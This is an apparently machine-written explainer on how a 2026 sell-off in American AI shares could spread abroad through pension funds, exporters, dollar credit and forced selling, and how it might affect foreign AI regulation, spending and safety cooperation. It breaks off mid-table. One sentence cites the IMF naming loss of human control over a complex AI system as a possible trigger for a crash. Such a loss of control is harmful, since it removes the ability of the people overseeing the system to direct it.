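# How an AI market correction in the United States would spread abroad and affect global AI governance

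## What an AI market correction is, and what it could change abroad

An AI market correction is a steep fall in share prices led by the companies that build artificial intelligence or supply its chips and data centres. Most of the largest of these companies are American, so the fall begins on American exchanges. It then spreads to other countries through their pension funds, exporters and lenders. Economists call any effect of one country's economic or financial events on another a spillover, and use contagion only for a spillover larger than the countries' normal links would produce.

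A crash in the AI industry's finances could affect policy abroad as well as prices. Governments outside the United States are deciding how strictly to regulate AI, how much to spend on their own computing, and how closely to cooperate on the technology's dangers. A crash could push any of these decisions in either direction. A sell-off in American AI shares began in October 2026, and its outcome is still unknown.

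### Corrections, bear markets and bubbles

A share index tracks the combined price of a set of shares, usually weighting each company by its market value. Investors call it a correction when an index falls at least 10 percent from its recent high, and a bear market when the fall reaches 20 percent. *Market Correction*, a guide from the American brokerage Charles Schwab, gives both thresholds. An index that peaks at 5,000 enters a correction at 4,500 and a bear market at 4,000. The thresholds depend only on the latest peak, so someone who bought in at 3,000 would still be a third better off at 4,000. On 20 November 2026 the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, closed more than 10 percent below its high, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 was briefly more than 20 percent below its own, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

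A fall of 10 percent counts as a correction whether or not the earlier price was too high. The word suggests that it was, and the business news site Quartz traces the term to the idea that prices are returning from overvalued levels to their longer-term trend.

Calling something a bubble, by contrast, is a judgement that its price is well above what its future earnings can justify. If the companies in the example eventually earn enough to justify an index of 3,800, then 5,000 was a bubble and 4,500 is still too high. If they earn enough to justify 5,500, there was no bubble and the fall has made the shares cheap. Nobody can know those earnings in advance, so people can usually identify a bubble with certainty only afterwards.

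In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has 191 member countries and lends to governments, judged that the potential overvaluation of American shares was only about half that of the dot-com boom, when internet shares surged between 1995 and 2000 and then crashed. Its main reason was that company profits were stronger this time. The estimate is nearly a year old, and share prices have both risen and fallen a good deal since.

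A bear market also differs from a recession, which Morningstar's *What’s the Difference Between a Bear Market and a Correction?* defines as at least two consecutive quarters of decline in gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces. The two often occur together, but an economy can keep growing while share prices fall. A crash also doesn't change what existing AI models can do, because share prices reflect what investors expect a company's owners to earn.

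### Why a few American companies weigh so much

MSCI (2026) compiles a global share index that covers 2,514 companies in 47 countries, or about 85 percent of the shares (by value) that investors around the world can buy. On 30 April 2026, American companies made up 63 percent of the index. Nine companies made up just under a quarter: Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Tesla, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia alone made up 4.9 percent, almost as much as all the Japanese companies in the index together (5.0 percent).

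If those nine fell by 20 percent and all other share prices stayed the same, the index would lose about 5 percent. This is only a rough guide to AI's weight in the index. Counting all of Apple and Tesla, which are only partly AI companies, makes the figure too high, while leaving out the many smaller chip, power and data-centre firms whose shares move on the same news makes it too low.

These weights matter abroad because so much money follows the index. By MSCI's count, investors used it as the benchmark for about 5.6 trillion dollars as of June 2025. A Dutch pension fund that copies the index puts about 63 cents of every euro into American shares, whatever its managers think of AI. A decade ago it would have put in noticeably less, because the American share of a broader version of the index rose by 9.9 percentage points in the ten years to the end of 2025.

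American share values have also grown much faster than the American economy. According to the IMF, they were worth 132 percent of annual output in 2001 and 226 percent in January 2026. A 10 percent fall would have wiped out paper wealth worth about 13 percent of annual output in 2001, and would wipe out about 23 percent now. Households tend to spend less when their savings shrink, which economists call the wealth effect. The IMF therefore thought that even a smaller correction than the dot-com crash could have a sizeable effect on consumption. Foreigners have bought more American shares over the past decade, so some of the losses and the resulting cuts in spending would occur abroad.

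The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, has the same worry. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the bank describing "extreme market concentration" in American technology and AI firms. When a few companies make up so much of an index's value, bad news about one or two of them can move the whole index.

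### Who pays for AI

A very large building programme underlies the share prices. Most of the money passes through the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run very large data centres and rent out computing. Their spending on long-lived assets, including chips from Nvidia and others, is their capital expenditure. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent the computing to train and run frontier models, the most capable current AI models. They pay for it partly with revenue from customers and partly with money from investors.

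Hyperscalers have paid for much of this out of their own profits, but lenders now fund a growing share. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a hyperscaler signs a long contract to use a data centre that somebody else owns, and the owner borrows against the promised payments. The loans come from banks, bond investors, or private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. Meta's 27-billion-dollar data centre in Louisiana works this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 percent of the joint venture that built it.

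Chipmakers also invest in their own customers. Nvidia holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, call this circular financing. They reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023 and found about 300 billion dollars of investment in shares and 650 billion of debt, in exchange for 1.4 trillion dollars of promised future revenue. They warn that trouble at one company lowers the expected revenue of the companies that funded it, which in turn lowers the value of the debt in those deals. Circular financing also makes it hard to tell how many chips customers would buy with their own money.

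Foreigners are involved in the US AI market as sellers and as investors. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, and other Asian exporters supply parts and equipment. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to the IMF's October forecast, as reported in Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Suppliers elsewhere therefore depend heavily on these two countries. For now, they are benefiting. The strongest economies of 2026 are those with deep ties to the AI hardware trade and little exposure to the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

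European savers lend to hyperscalers, which have begun to sell bonds in euros. Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, wrote in a letter of 6 November that euro-area investors had absorbed these bonds smoothly. In a correction, Taiwan would therefore lose money mostly as a seller and the euro area mostly as a shareholder and lender, so their governments would hear from quite different people about it.

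### Three decisions for governments abroad

AI governance consists of the laws, public bodies, company commitments and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI. A correction in the United States could affect three decisions that other governments make as part of AI governance or alongside it.

One question is how far to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It applies to American companies that sell in Europe. After a correction, European governments could loosen such duties, leave them alone or add to them.

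Governments also decide how much to spend on sovereign AI, the usual name for a state's effort to have chips, data centres, models or skills under its own control. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved about 1.25 billion dollars over five years for a national AI programme, part of which subsidises computing for Indian researchers and start-ups. In Europe, part of the question is where private savings go. In the same letter Lagarde argued that better-connected capital markets would help channel Europe's large pool of savings into productive investment, including AI infrastructure. Some of those savings now go into the bonds of American hyperscalers.

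The remaining decision is how closely to cooperate with other states on the safety of advanced AI, for example through shared testing, common standards, incident reports or agreed limits. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI safety institutes, and its members have since run joint tests of AI models.

The three need not move together. A finance ministry short of money might cut its AI programme in the same year that parliament tightens the law. A government that decides to build its own models might spend more and cooperate less, because it now has something to protect. Governments set budgets every year, while the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law, so any early effect of the present sell-off is more likely to appear in spending than in legislation.

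### Three causes of a correction

Governments will respond to what they think caused the fall as well as to its size. Three explanations matter most, and each poses a different problem for governments abroad.

**The technology disappoints.** AI shares are expensive because investors forecast very large profits. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that markets remain vulnerable to disappointing news about the rate and form of AI adoption. Nvidia's shares fell more than 7 percent on 4 December 2026 as investors questioned whether AI sales could cover the cost of the infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

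Profits can disappoint, however, for two nearly opposite reasons. The tools may do less than their buyers hoped, which would give governments less reason to hurry over rules and make subsidies harder to defend. Or the tools may work well, but competitors may sell similar ones for less. The ECB counts competition from cheaper models among the threats to AI earnings, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Some of these cheaper models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. A correction caused by open-weight models would leave AI more widespread than before, and probably harder to regulate.

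**Interest rates rise.** If investors can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a promise of 100 dollars in ten years is worth about 61 dollars today, because 61 dollars would grow to 100 at that rate. At 6 percent, the same promise is worth about 56 dollars, or 9 percent less. A promise of 100 dollars in two years would lose less than 2 percent of its value. Much of the profit that investors expect from AI is years away, so higher interest rates sharply reduce the value of AI shares. Vamvakidis and Wu say this is one way that rising government bond yields, the interest that governments pay on their borrowing, could bring AI prices down.

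In 2026, energy prices have pushed up inflation, central banks have been raising rates, and the ECB reports a considerable rise in long-term yields. A correction caused by higher rates would not show whether AI works. But governments also borrow at those rates, so a state that wants to buy chips while they are cheap may be unable to afford the loan.

**Investors expect regulation.** Shares can also fall because investors expect politicians to act. After the Democrats won the American midterm elections in November 2026, investors worried that the result would slow data-centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30 percent of the data-centre capacity that the United States is expected to add in 2028 (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq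 enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that investors also anticipated more regulation and more oversight from Congress.

In this case a policy change causes share prices to fall, which makes later events easy to misread. If other countries tighten their rules in 2027, the fall in share prices may have had little to do with it, since the same public hostility to data centres could have caused both. A foreign government could also do the opposite and offer to host projects that American politics had blocked.

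The causes of a sell-off are hard to tell apart while it is happening. Higher interest rates should pull down other assets whose returns lie far in the future, most plainly long-dated government bonds. Fear of American construction limits should hurt owners of American data centres more than chip designers, who can sell elsewhere. On 5 November, shares in several data-centre companies fell further than Nvidia's, but shares in the chip designer AMD fell about as far as theirs, and Reuters listed worries about financing and the returns on AI spending alongside the election.

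## How a fall in share prices in one country reaches others

Shares in Seoul and Frankfurt often fall within hours of a fall in New York, but losses of jobs and tax revenue take months. Foreign owners of American shares become poorer and may spend less. American companies order less equipment from abroad. Lenders charge more, indebted funds sell whatever they can, and investors look harder at similar companies in their own countries. Some of these effects are much weaker than one would expect from the headline losses, so a correction could frighten foreign governments well before it did them much economic harm, or even if it never did.

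### Losses on American shares

Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and formerly the second most senior official at the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that foreign investors would lose more than 15 trillion dollars if American shares fell as far as they did in the dot-com crash. That is about 20 percent of the yearly output of all countries other than the United States. The dot-com crash itself cost foreign investors about 2 trillion dollars, which was less than 10 percent of that output at the time. The Catalan newspaper Ara reprinted her essay for *The Economist* as *What if the AI bubble bursts* (2025).

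In *The Third Wave*, a speech at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Gopinath (2026) put foreign holdings of American shares at about 41 trillion dollars, or 44 percent of the rest of the world's output, up from about 20 percent before the 2008 crisis. The S&P 500 lost roughly half its value between March 2000 and October 2002. A fall of that size would cost foreign shareholders about 20 trillion dollars, so her earlier estimate of 15 trillion looks, if anything, low.

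But 41 trillion dollars is a high estimate. A US Treasury survey found that foreigners held about 17 trillion dollars of US shares as ordinary portfolio investments in June 2024, and prices have not risen nearly enough since then to explain the difference. The larger total probably includes controlling stakes, such as a German carmaker's ownership of its American factories. Few German households would spend less because the estimated value of those factories had fallen. If share prices had halved in 2024, foreigners would have lost 8 or 9 trillion dollars by the Treasury's count, around 10 percent of their countries' annual output.

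To get from lost wealth to lost spending, economists multiply the loss by the amount that households cut their yearly spending for each dollar they lose. Estimates for American shareholders often come out near 3 cents. Estimates for continental Europe tend to be lower, because fewer households own shares directly, and 1 cent is a cautious figure. Taking Gopinath's loss of 20 percent of GDP:

- at 1 cent, spending falls by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 percent of GDP;
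- at 3 cents, it falls by 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 percent of GDP.

Using the Treasury's narrower count halves both results. For the United States, Gopinath estimated a loss of about 70 percent of GDP and a cut of two percentage points in growth, which implies just under 3 cents of lost output per dollar of lost wealth. In the 2026 speech she raised the cut to 2.5 points, enough for a recession. So a crash on the dot-com scale would hurt Americans three or four times as much as foreigners by this route, even if both reacted equally to their losses.

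A 10 percent fall in share prices would cost foreigners the equivalent of about 4.4 percent of their output on the widest count. They would cut their spending by between 0.04 and 0.13 percent of GDP as a result, which is too little to notice in the statistics.

Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI boom*, a post of 17 August on the ECB's staff blog, that euro-area households have about 440 billion euros at risk in American technology shares, mostly through cheap index funds and often without knowing it. If those shares halved in value, households would lose 220 billion euros, about 1.4 percent of the euro area's yearly output. If they cut their spending by 3 cents for each euro lost, they would spend 6.6 billion euros less, or 0.04 percent of output. Insurers and pension funds also hold American technology shares on households' behalf, so the full effect would be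 larger, but it would have to be many times larger to cause a recession.

Some countries are much more exposed than average. Norway's government saves its oil revenue in a fund that held roughly two-fifths of its money in American shares at the end of 2025. Norwegian governments aim to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, which pays for about a quarter of the national budget. If American shares lost half their value and nothing else changed, the fund would lose about a fifth of its value. The government could spread the spending cuts over several years, but it would eventually have about a fifth less to spend from the fund each year.

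The exchange rate can reduce or increase foreign shareholders' losses. Suppose a Dutch saver owns American shares worth 100 euros, and their price in dollars falls by 20 percent. If the dollar holds steady against the euro, she loses 20 euros. If the dollar rises by 10 percent, she loses only 12, and if it falls by 10 percent, she loses 28. In past crises investors bought dollars for safety, even when the crisis began in the United States, and the stronger dollar reduced foreign shareholders' losses. Gopinath doubts that investors would do so again. The dollar fell against most major currencies in 2025, although most economists had expected American tariffs and deficits to push it up, and foreign investors have been paying to insure themselves against further falls.

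### Falling orders for exporters

A fall in share prices reduces orders for chips indirectly, by making it more expensive for companies to raise money. A company must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum from shareholders, and lenders usually charge more interest too. Projects that were barely worth building are then no longer worth it. The companies that depend most on outside money cut their orders first, which reduces sales for their suppliers and then for those suppliers' own suppliers.

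A fall in share prices matters much less to companies with plenty of cash. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of Wall Street Journal reporting from the IMF's October meetings, quotes Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, saying that the large hyperscalers entered this cycle with a lot of cash. Smaller firms lacked such reserves. In the week of those meetings, the bonds of Nvidia's customer CoreWeave lost value, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed their public share offerings, citing market volatility. The effect on exporters therefore depends mostly on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, which can keep spending through a bad year on the stock market if their managers still expect good returns.

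The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on data centres and related infrastructure will exceed 10 trillion dollars over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. Cutting that by a quarter would remove about 0.9 percent of GDP from yearly demand. Asian exporters would bear a good part of the loss. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year before, and Japan's were a fifth higher. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that this growth has masked weak consumer spending in the region.

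The closest precedent is 2001. World semiconductor sales fell by about a third that year as technology companies stopped ordering and used up their inventories. Taiwan's exports fell by about 17 percent, and its economy shrank for the first time in decades. The number of internet users kept rising, but Taiwan's exporters suffered because customers had ordered too much equipment too early. An AI correction could hurt them in the same way even if AI use kept growing.

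Countries that sell nothing to data centres would also lose sales, because Americans would buy less overall. Gopinath's crash would cut the growth of American consumption by 3.5 percentage points. The United States imported about 4.1 trillion dollars of goods and services in 2024. If imports fell in proportion to consumption, foreign sellers would lose about 140 billion dollars, or nearly 0.2 percent of the rest of the world's output. In a recession, imports usually fall by more than that. The direct wealth effect abroad, at 1 cent per dollar of lost wealth, was about the same size as this 140 billion dollar loss. The IMF warned in January 2026 that even poor and heavily indebted countries with little connection to technology would face weaker demand and higher interest rates on their foreign borrowing.

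### Dearer credit and forced selling

Borrowing costs rise abroad partly because many banks outside the United States lend in dollars. A European bank that lends dollars to a company for five years often borrows those dollars for only a few weeks or months and has to keep renewing the loans. If American lenders become nervous, the bank must pay more, find dollars elsewhere, or call in some of its own loans, including those to borrowers unconnected to the original trouble.

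This happened on a large scale in 2008, and the US Federal Reserve lent dollars to other central banks, which passed them on to their own banks. These loans peaked at about 580 billion dollars in December 2008. In 2013 the Federal Reserve made the arrangement permanent for the central banks of the euro area, Japan, Britain, Canada and Switzerland. It did not include Taiwan or South Korea, though both hold large dollar reserves.

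Funds that invest with borrowed money spread losses more mechanically. Suppose a fund holds 100 dollars of shares, half of them bought with a loan, and its lender requires that the loan never exceed half the value of the shares. If prices fall by 20 percent, the fund has shares worth 80 dollars and still owes 50, so only 30 dollars belong to its investors. To get back within the limit, it must sell another 20 dollars of shares, a quarter of what it has left, and use the money to repay part of the loan. A fund in this position will sell whatever it can sell quickly, which may well be Korean shares or Brazilian bonds, and their prices then fall for reasons unrelated to Korea or Brazil.

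Funds without debt can end up doing something similar, because they have to raise cash when savers ask for their money back. According to Andersson and colleagues, a fund tends to sell first what is easy to sell and then, if the fall continues, assets whose prices have already collapsed. This pushes prices down further and leads more savers to withdraw. Andersson and colleagues think this makes a fall in American technology shares a matter for the euro area's financial stability and not only for shareholders. According to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), the IMF's October 2026 report on financial stability also named investors' exposures and the financing links between AI companies as ways for an AI correction to spread worldwide.

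The household calculations above count only how much less savers spend after a loss. They leave out forced selling, which can lower the price of assets those savers never owned.

### Wake-up calls

Investors may also learn something from a foreign crash that makes them re-examine companies at home. If an American data-centre developer cannot repay its loans because its tenants left, lenders to a similar developer in Australia will want to look at its tenants' contracts, even if they had not been checking them before. Economists call this the wake-up call account. It does not require money to cross a border or anyone to panic.

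*The Global Crisis and Equity Market Contagion* (Bekaert, Ehrmann, Fratzscher and Mehl, 2014) examines how falls in share prices spread during the 2007–09 crisis. It groups shares from 55 countries into 415 portfolios by country and industry, uses the links between markets before the crisis to predict how far each portfolio would fall, and then looks for falls that those links cannot explain. The United States and the global financial sector accounted for only small additional falls. Much larger ones came from within each country, as shares that had not previously moved closely with their home market began to fall with it. This effect was strongest in countries with weak public finances, weak institutions or other domestic problems.

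This is mildly encouraging for governments, since it means their own policies had some influence on how badly they were hit. For AI, it suggests investors would be hardest on places that had copied the American boom most closely, with expensive data centres, a lot of borrowing and few customers signed up. The euro area has seen little of this kind of boom so far. Andersson and colleagues note that "old economy" companies dominate its stock markets, that its share prices are much lower relative to profits than American ones, and that its digital firms do not seem overvalued.

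In 2000, Germany still had its own exchange for young technology companies, the Neuer Markt. Its leading shares lost about 95 percent of their value, and the operator closed it in 2003.

### The global financial cycle

Hélène Rey, an economist at London Business School, argued in a 2013 paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole conference that share prices, lending and flows of money between countries rise and fall together around the world. She called this pattern the global financial cycle. It follows investors' appetite for risk, which she measured with the VIX, an index of how much volatility traders expect in American shares. American interest rates help to drive the cycle. When the Federal Reserve raises rates, big international banks and funds borrow less and take fewer risks, and credit tightens even in countries whose own central banks have not raised rates.

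Textbooks taught that a country can have any two of three things: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of money across its borders, and control of its own interest rates. A country that let its currency float could therefore let money move freely and still set its own rates. If American shares fell and foreign demand weakened, its central bank would cut interest rates, the currency would fall, and its exports would become cheaper. Rey thought the global financial cycle had largely removed this protection. In her view, a country that wants to control its own credit conditions must restrict the movement of money, whether or not its currency floats.

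Many economists think Rey went too far. Maurice Obstfeld, Jonathan Ostry and Mahvash Qureshi studied about 40 emerging economies between 1986 and 2013 and found that global financial conditions had a stronger effect on those with fixed exchange rates, where credit and house prices grew faster in good times and banks took on more debt. Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Andrew Rose found that common global factors seldom explain more than a quarter of the variation in money flowing into and out of countries. Rey and Silvia Miranda-Agrippino later found that a single global factor accounts for about a fifth of the movement in the prices of more than 800 risky assets, which is a lot for one factor but leaves most of the movement to other causes.

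There is fairly good evidence that a floating currency helps protect a country from a fall in share prices abroad, though hardly anyone claims that it blocks all the effects. It helps less when companies have borrowed in dollars, because a fall in their own currency makes those debts harder to repay. It also helps only if the central bank is free to cut interest rates. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, but inflation makes such cuts harder in 2026. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 percent this year, as Xinhua reported, and Andersson and colleagues write that there is markedly less room for interest rate cuts or extra public spending than after the dot-com crash.

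Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments have some of the largest AI ambitions, tie their currencies to the dollar. They therefore more or less have to follow American interest rates, even if those rates are wrong for their economies.

Money leaving the United States could help some other economies. In its October 2025 forecast, the IMF modelled a fall in foreign demand for American assets. In the model, savings moved to other regions, interest rates there fell, and euro area output rose slightly. A correction that made investors avoid American companies in particular could make it cheaper to raise money in Europe, provided that investors didn't become less willing to take risks in general.

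### Contagion and ordinary interdependence

Whether a fall that spreads from one market to another counts as contagion depends on how closely the two were linked beforehand. Economists used to test for contagion by comparing the correlation between two markets before and during a crash. Correlation measures how closely two markets move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If it was much higher during the crash, they concluded that the crash had changed the connection between the markets.

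Forbes and Rigobon (2002), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, showed that correlations between markets rise in a crash even when the connection between them stays the same. Suppose a foreign market always moves by a fixed proportion of the American market's movement, plus some movement caused by local news. On quiet days the American market hardly moves, so local news causes most of the movement abroad and the correlation is low. In a crash the American movements are much larger and cause most of the movement abroad, so the correlation rises, though an American fall of 1 percent has the same effect abroad as before.

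Their adjustment removes this illusion:

r* = r / √(1 + d(1 − r²))

Here r is the correlation during the crash, and d is the proportional rise in the variance of the market where the crash began. Variance measures how widely daily returns are spread around their average. If r = 0.8 and d = 2, meaning that the variance has risen by 200 percent and is now three times its calm level, then:

1. 1 − r² = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36
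2. 1 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.72, and its square root is about 1.31
3. r* = 0.8 / 1.31 ≈ 0.61

If the variance of the American market triples in a crash, its correlation with a foreign market can rise from 0.61 to 0.8 without any change in the link between them. Suppose the foreign market moves one for one with the American market, the American variance is 1 in calm times, and local news adds a variance of 1.69. The squared correlation is the American share of the foreign market's variance, 1 / 2.69, so the correlation is 0.61. If the American variance triples, that share becomes 3 / 4.69 and the correlation rises to 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 in the crash would therefore show contagion, meaning a stronger link, only if the correlation had been lower than 0.61 beforehand, such as 0.3.

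In the working-paper version of their study, Forbes and Rigobon (1999) compared the Hong Kong stock market with 27 others in the month after it crashed in October 1997. The usual test found contagion in 15 of them, but after the adjustment it remained only in Italy. The correlation between Hong Kong and the Netherlands, for example, was 0.35 over the whole period and 0.74 in that month, but the adjustment reduced the second figure to 0.40. They got much the same result for the Mexican crisis of 1994 and, more relevant here, for the American crash of October 1987.

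Their title claims more than these tests can support. France's adjusted correlation with Hong Kong rose from 0.25 in the calm period to 0.60 in the crash, but the test did not count this as contagion because one month of data left a wide margin of error. The tests therefore found no contagion partly because they had too little data to detect it.

The adjustment also assumes that nothing hit both markets at once. Giancarlo Corsetti, Marcello Pericoli and Massimo Sbracia objected in 2005 that the test is biased towards finding no contagion. Their own version found contagion in some countries after the Hong Kong crash but not in others. An AI correction would badly violate the assumption that the markets had no shock in common. If a cheap new model convinces investors everywhere that AI will earn less than they had hoped, shares in Nvidia in California and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix in South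 Korea will fall together on the same news, without either fall causing the other.

Policy makers care about the difference because the two call for different remedies. Forbes and Rigobon noted that if a crash can spread to countries with sound economies, there is a case for the IMF to provide large sums. If countries merely suffer in line with existing connections, their regulators could have measured those connections in advance, and emergency money would only postpone losses that were coming anyway.

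### Why 2008 was so much worse than 2000

Share prices fell by similar amounts in the last two great American crashes, and the consequences abroad were nothing alike.

| | 2000–02 | 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500, peak to trough | about 49% | about 57% |
| Growth of US output in the worst year | about 1% (2001) | about −2.6% (2009) |
| Growth of world output in the worst year | about 2.5% (2001) | about −0.1% (2009) |
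| Change in the volume of world goods trade | roughly zero (2001) | about −12% (2009) |

Even the milder downturn, in 2001, halved world growth from nearly 5 percent the year before, though the attacks of 11 September and higher interest rates also contributed. Trade stopped growing in 2001 but collapsed in 2009, as frightened households and companies around the world put off buying cars and machinery, the goods that countries trade most.

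Debt is the main reason that losses on American subprime mortgages did far more damage to the rest of the economy than the larger fall in share prices after 2000. Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with poor credit records, and by late 2007 economists put the losses on them at about 250 billion dollars. Shareholders had lost several trillion dollars after 2000. When a share falls to zero, its owner is poorer, but the loss usually goes no further. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses money and may then be unable to repay its own debts. A bank with 4 dollars of its own money behind every 100 dollars of loans is bankrupt once 4 percent of the loans become worthless, and other banks will refuse to lend to it long before then. It then stops lending, even to customers who would repay.

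American households had also borrowed much more. According to Gopinath, their debts rose from 70 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 97 percent just before the crisis. A family that owes 180,000 dollars on a house worth 200,000 loses everything it has put in if house prices fall by a tenth, and still owes the 180,000. Families in that position cut their spending by much more than 3 cents for each dollar lost. Banks in Germany, Switzerland and Britain had bought securities backed by American mortgages, often with borrowed dollars.

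Telephone companies also borrowed heavily around 2000. WorldCom, an American company that had taken on large debts to build internet networks, went bankrupt in July 2002 in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. European telephone companies spent more than 100 billion euros, much of it borrowed, on licences for mobile internet. The losses were painful, but they were spread among many bondholders and banks that could afford them.

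The AI boom falls somewhere between the dot-com boom and the one that ended in 2007. Gopinath notes that American household debt is back down to 67 percent of GDP and that banks are in much better shape than in 2007, so she thinks a crash would look more like the dot-com one. She worries instead about the federal government, whose debt has risen from about 40 to 108 percent of GDP since then. She also worries about hedge funds and other lenders outside the banking system, because regulators know less about what they own.

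The IMF noted in January that many of the most important AI companies are not publicly traded, and that their borrowing could cause problems that the dot-com crash did not. The debt currently looks too small to cause a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, and most of the borrowers' best customers are very profitable. This assessment would change if the hyperscalers themselves began to depend on borrowed money.

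### What an AI correction might cost the world

Andersson and colleagues think that a correction is likely even if today's prices are sensible. Their argument builds on work by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. While a new technology is a small experiment, its failure would bring down only a few companies, and investors can protect themselves by owning other assets. The shares are valuable because the possible gains are huge. As the whole economy comes to depend on the technology, its problems affect other assets too, so owning them gives little protection. Investors then want a higher return for taking the risk, so they pay less for the shares, even though the technology has succeeded. On this account, railways, electricity and the internet all changed the world and all produced a crash along the way.

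It explains well why success and a crash can go together, but it is a poor guide to timing, as the five ECB economists admit. Prices could double first and then fall back to a level higher than today's. The economists also do not estimate the damage to the euro area's output. They base their warning on how closely European and American shares have historically moved together, and on the lack of room for central banks and governments to respond.

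In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would take 0.4 percent off global growth compared with its main forecast. The assumptions come from *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025), the opening chapter of the IMF's October 2025 forecast. It assumes that the gap between the interest rates companies and governments pay widens by half a percentage point in rich countries and China, and by a full point in other emerging economies. It also assumes that American share prices fall modestly, by an unspecified amount, and that the strain lasts for two years. The IMF's model divides the world into ten regions and allows central banks to cut interest rates in response.

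The 0.4 percent figure includes the effect of more expensive credit for companies everywhere as well as the fall in share prices, so a correction that left credit cheap would do less damage. The chapter reports this effect only in combination with a separate rise in government borrowing costs. The correction and the rise in borrowing costs together reduce world investment by 3 percent and world output by 0.6 percent in 2026. Emerging economies other than China suffer most in the short run, even though they have few AI companies, because lenders charge them more when lenders anywhere become nervous.

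In October 2026 the IMF published three scenarios for AI's effect on the world economy. In the best case, AI raises productivity and growth is strong without much inflation. In the middle case, chipmakers cannot keep up with demand, so prices and interest rates rise before the benefits of AI arrive. In the worst case, AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than investors expect. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices fall sharply and the dollar weakens. 凤凰网 reported that this scenario would reduce world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, affecting both rich and poor countries. The IMF stressed that it was not predicting the worst case and did not say which scenario was most likely.

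The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. Xinhua reported that the IMF estimated this reduced world growth in 2026 by about 0.3 points, after other producers and stockpiles made up some of the loss. The AI crash would reduce growth by more than four times as much. If world growth in 2028 would otherwise be near the 3.4 percent that the IMF forecasts for 2027, the crash would lower it to about 2.1 percent, slightly below the 2001 rate and well above the 2009 rate.

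With a weaker dollar, foreigners who own American shares would lose on the currency as well as on the price, and Asian exporters who charge in dollars would earn less in their own currencies on what they still sold. Governments and companies that owe dollars would find their debts a little easier to repay. This is roughly the reverse of 2008, when the dollar rose and dollar debtors were among the worst affected.

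The IMF also named a trigger unrelated to profits. Confidence in the whole industry could break if people lost control of a complex AI system or used one for a devastating cyberattack. Foreign governments would then face falling exports, nervous lenders and clear evidence of AI's dangers in the same month, and there would be much less doubt than usual about the cause of the crash.

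## The sell-off of autumn 2026 and the countries it hit

Between 6 October and 20 November 2026 the S&P 500 lost 11.6 percent, an ordinary correction. By then the main indexes in Tokyo and Taipei were 27.7 percent below their peaks, and South Korea's main index, the Kospi, was 46.6 percent below its peak, according to Lee (2026) in *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*. Stocks have fallen much further in the countries that supply the American companies leading the AI boom, and in South Korea the decline began months earlier.

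### From the September warnings to the December fall

The sell-off began on Monday 14 September, when AI shares fell around the world. The leaders of the biggest AI companies had warned about the risks of developing the technology so fast, and Reuters' *AI risk warnings rattle global markets* (2026) called this the starkest threat yet to the industry's spending. The Nasdaq-100 fell 1.2 percent in early trading, to a six-week low. Investors presumably feared that slower development, whether companies chose it or governments imposed it, would reduce orders for chips and data centres.

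US stocks recovered quickly. On 6 October the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers almost every company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, both closed at records. Nvidia was worth nearly 6 trillion dollars, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). But the rise was already narrow. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was still about 5 percent below its August peak, according to The Straits Times's *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

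| Close on | S&P 500 | Below record | Nasdaq Composite | Below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,819 | – | 27,600 | – |
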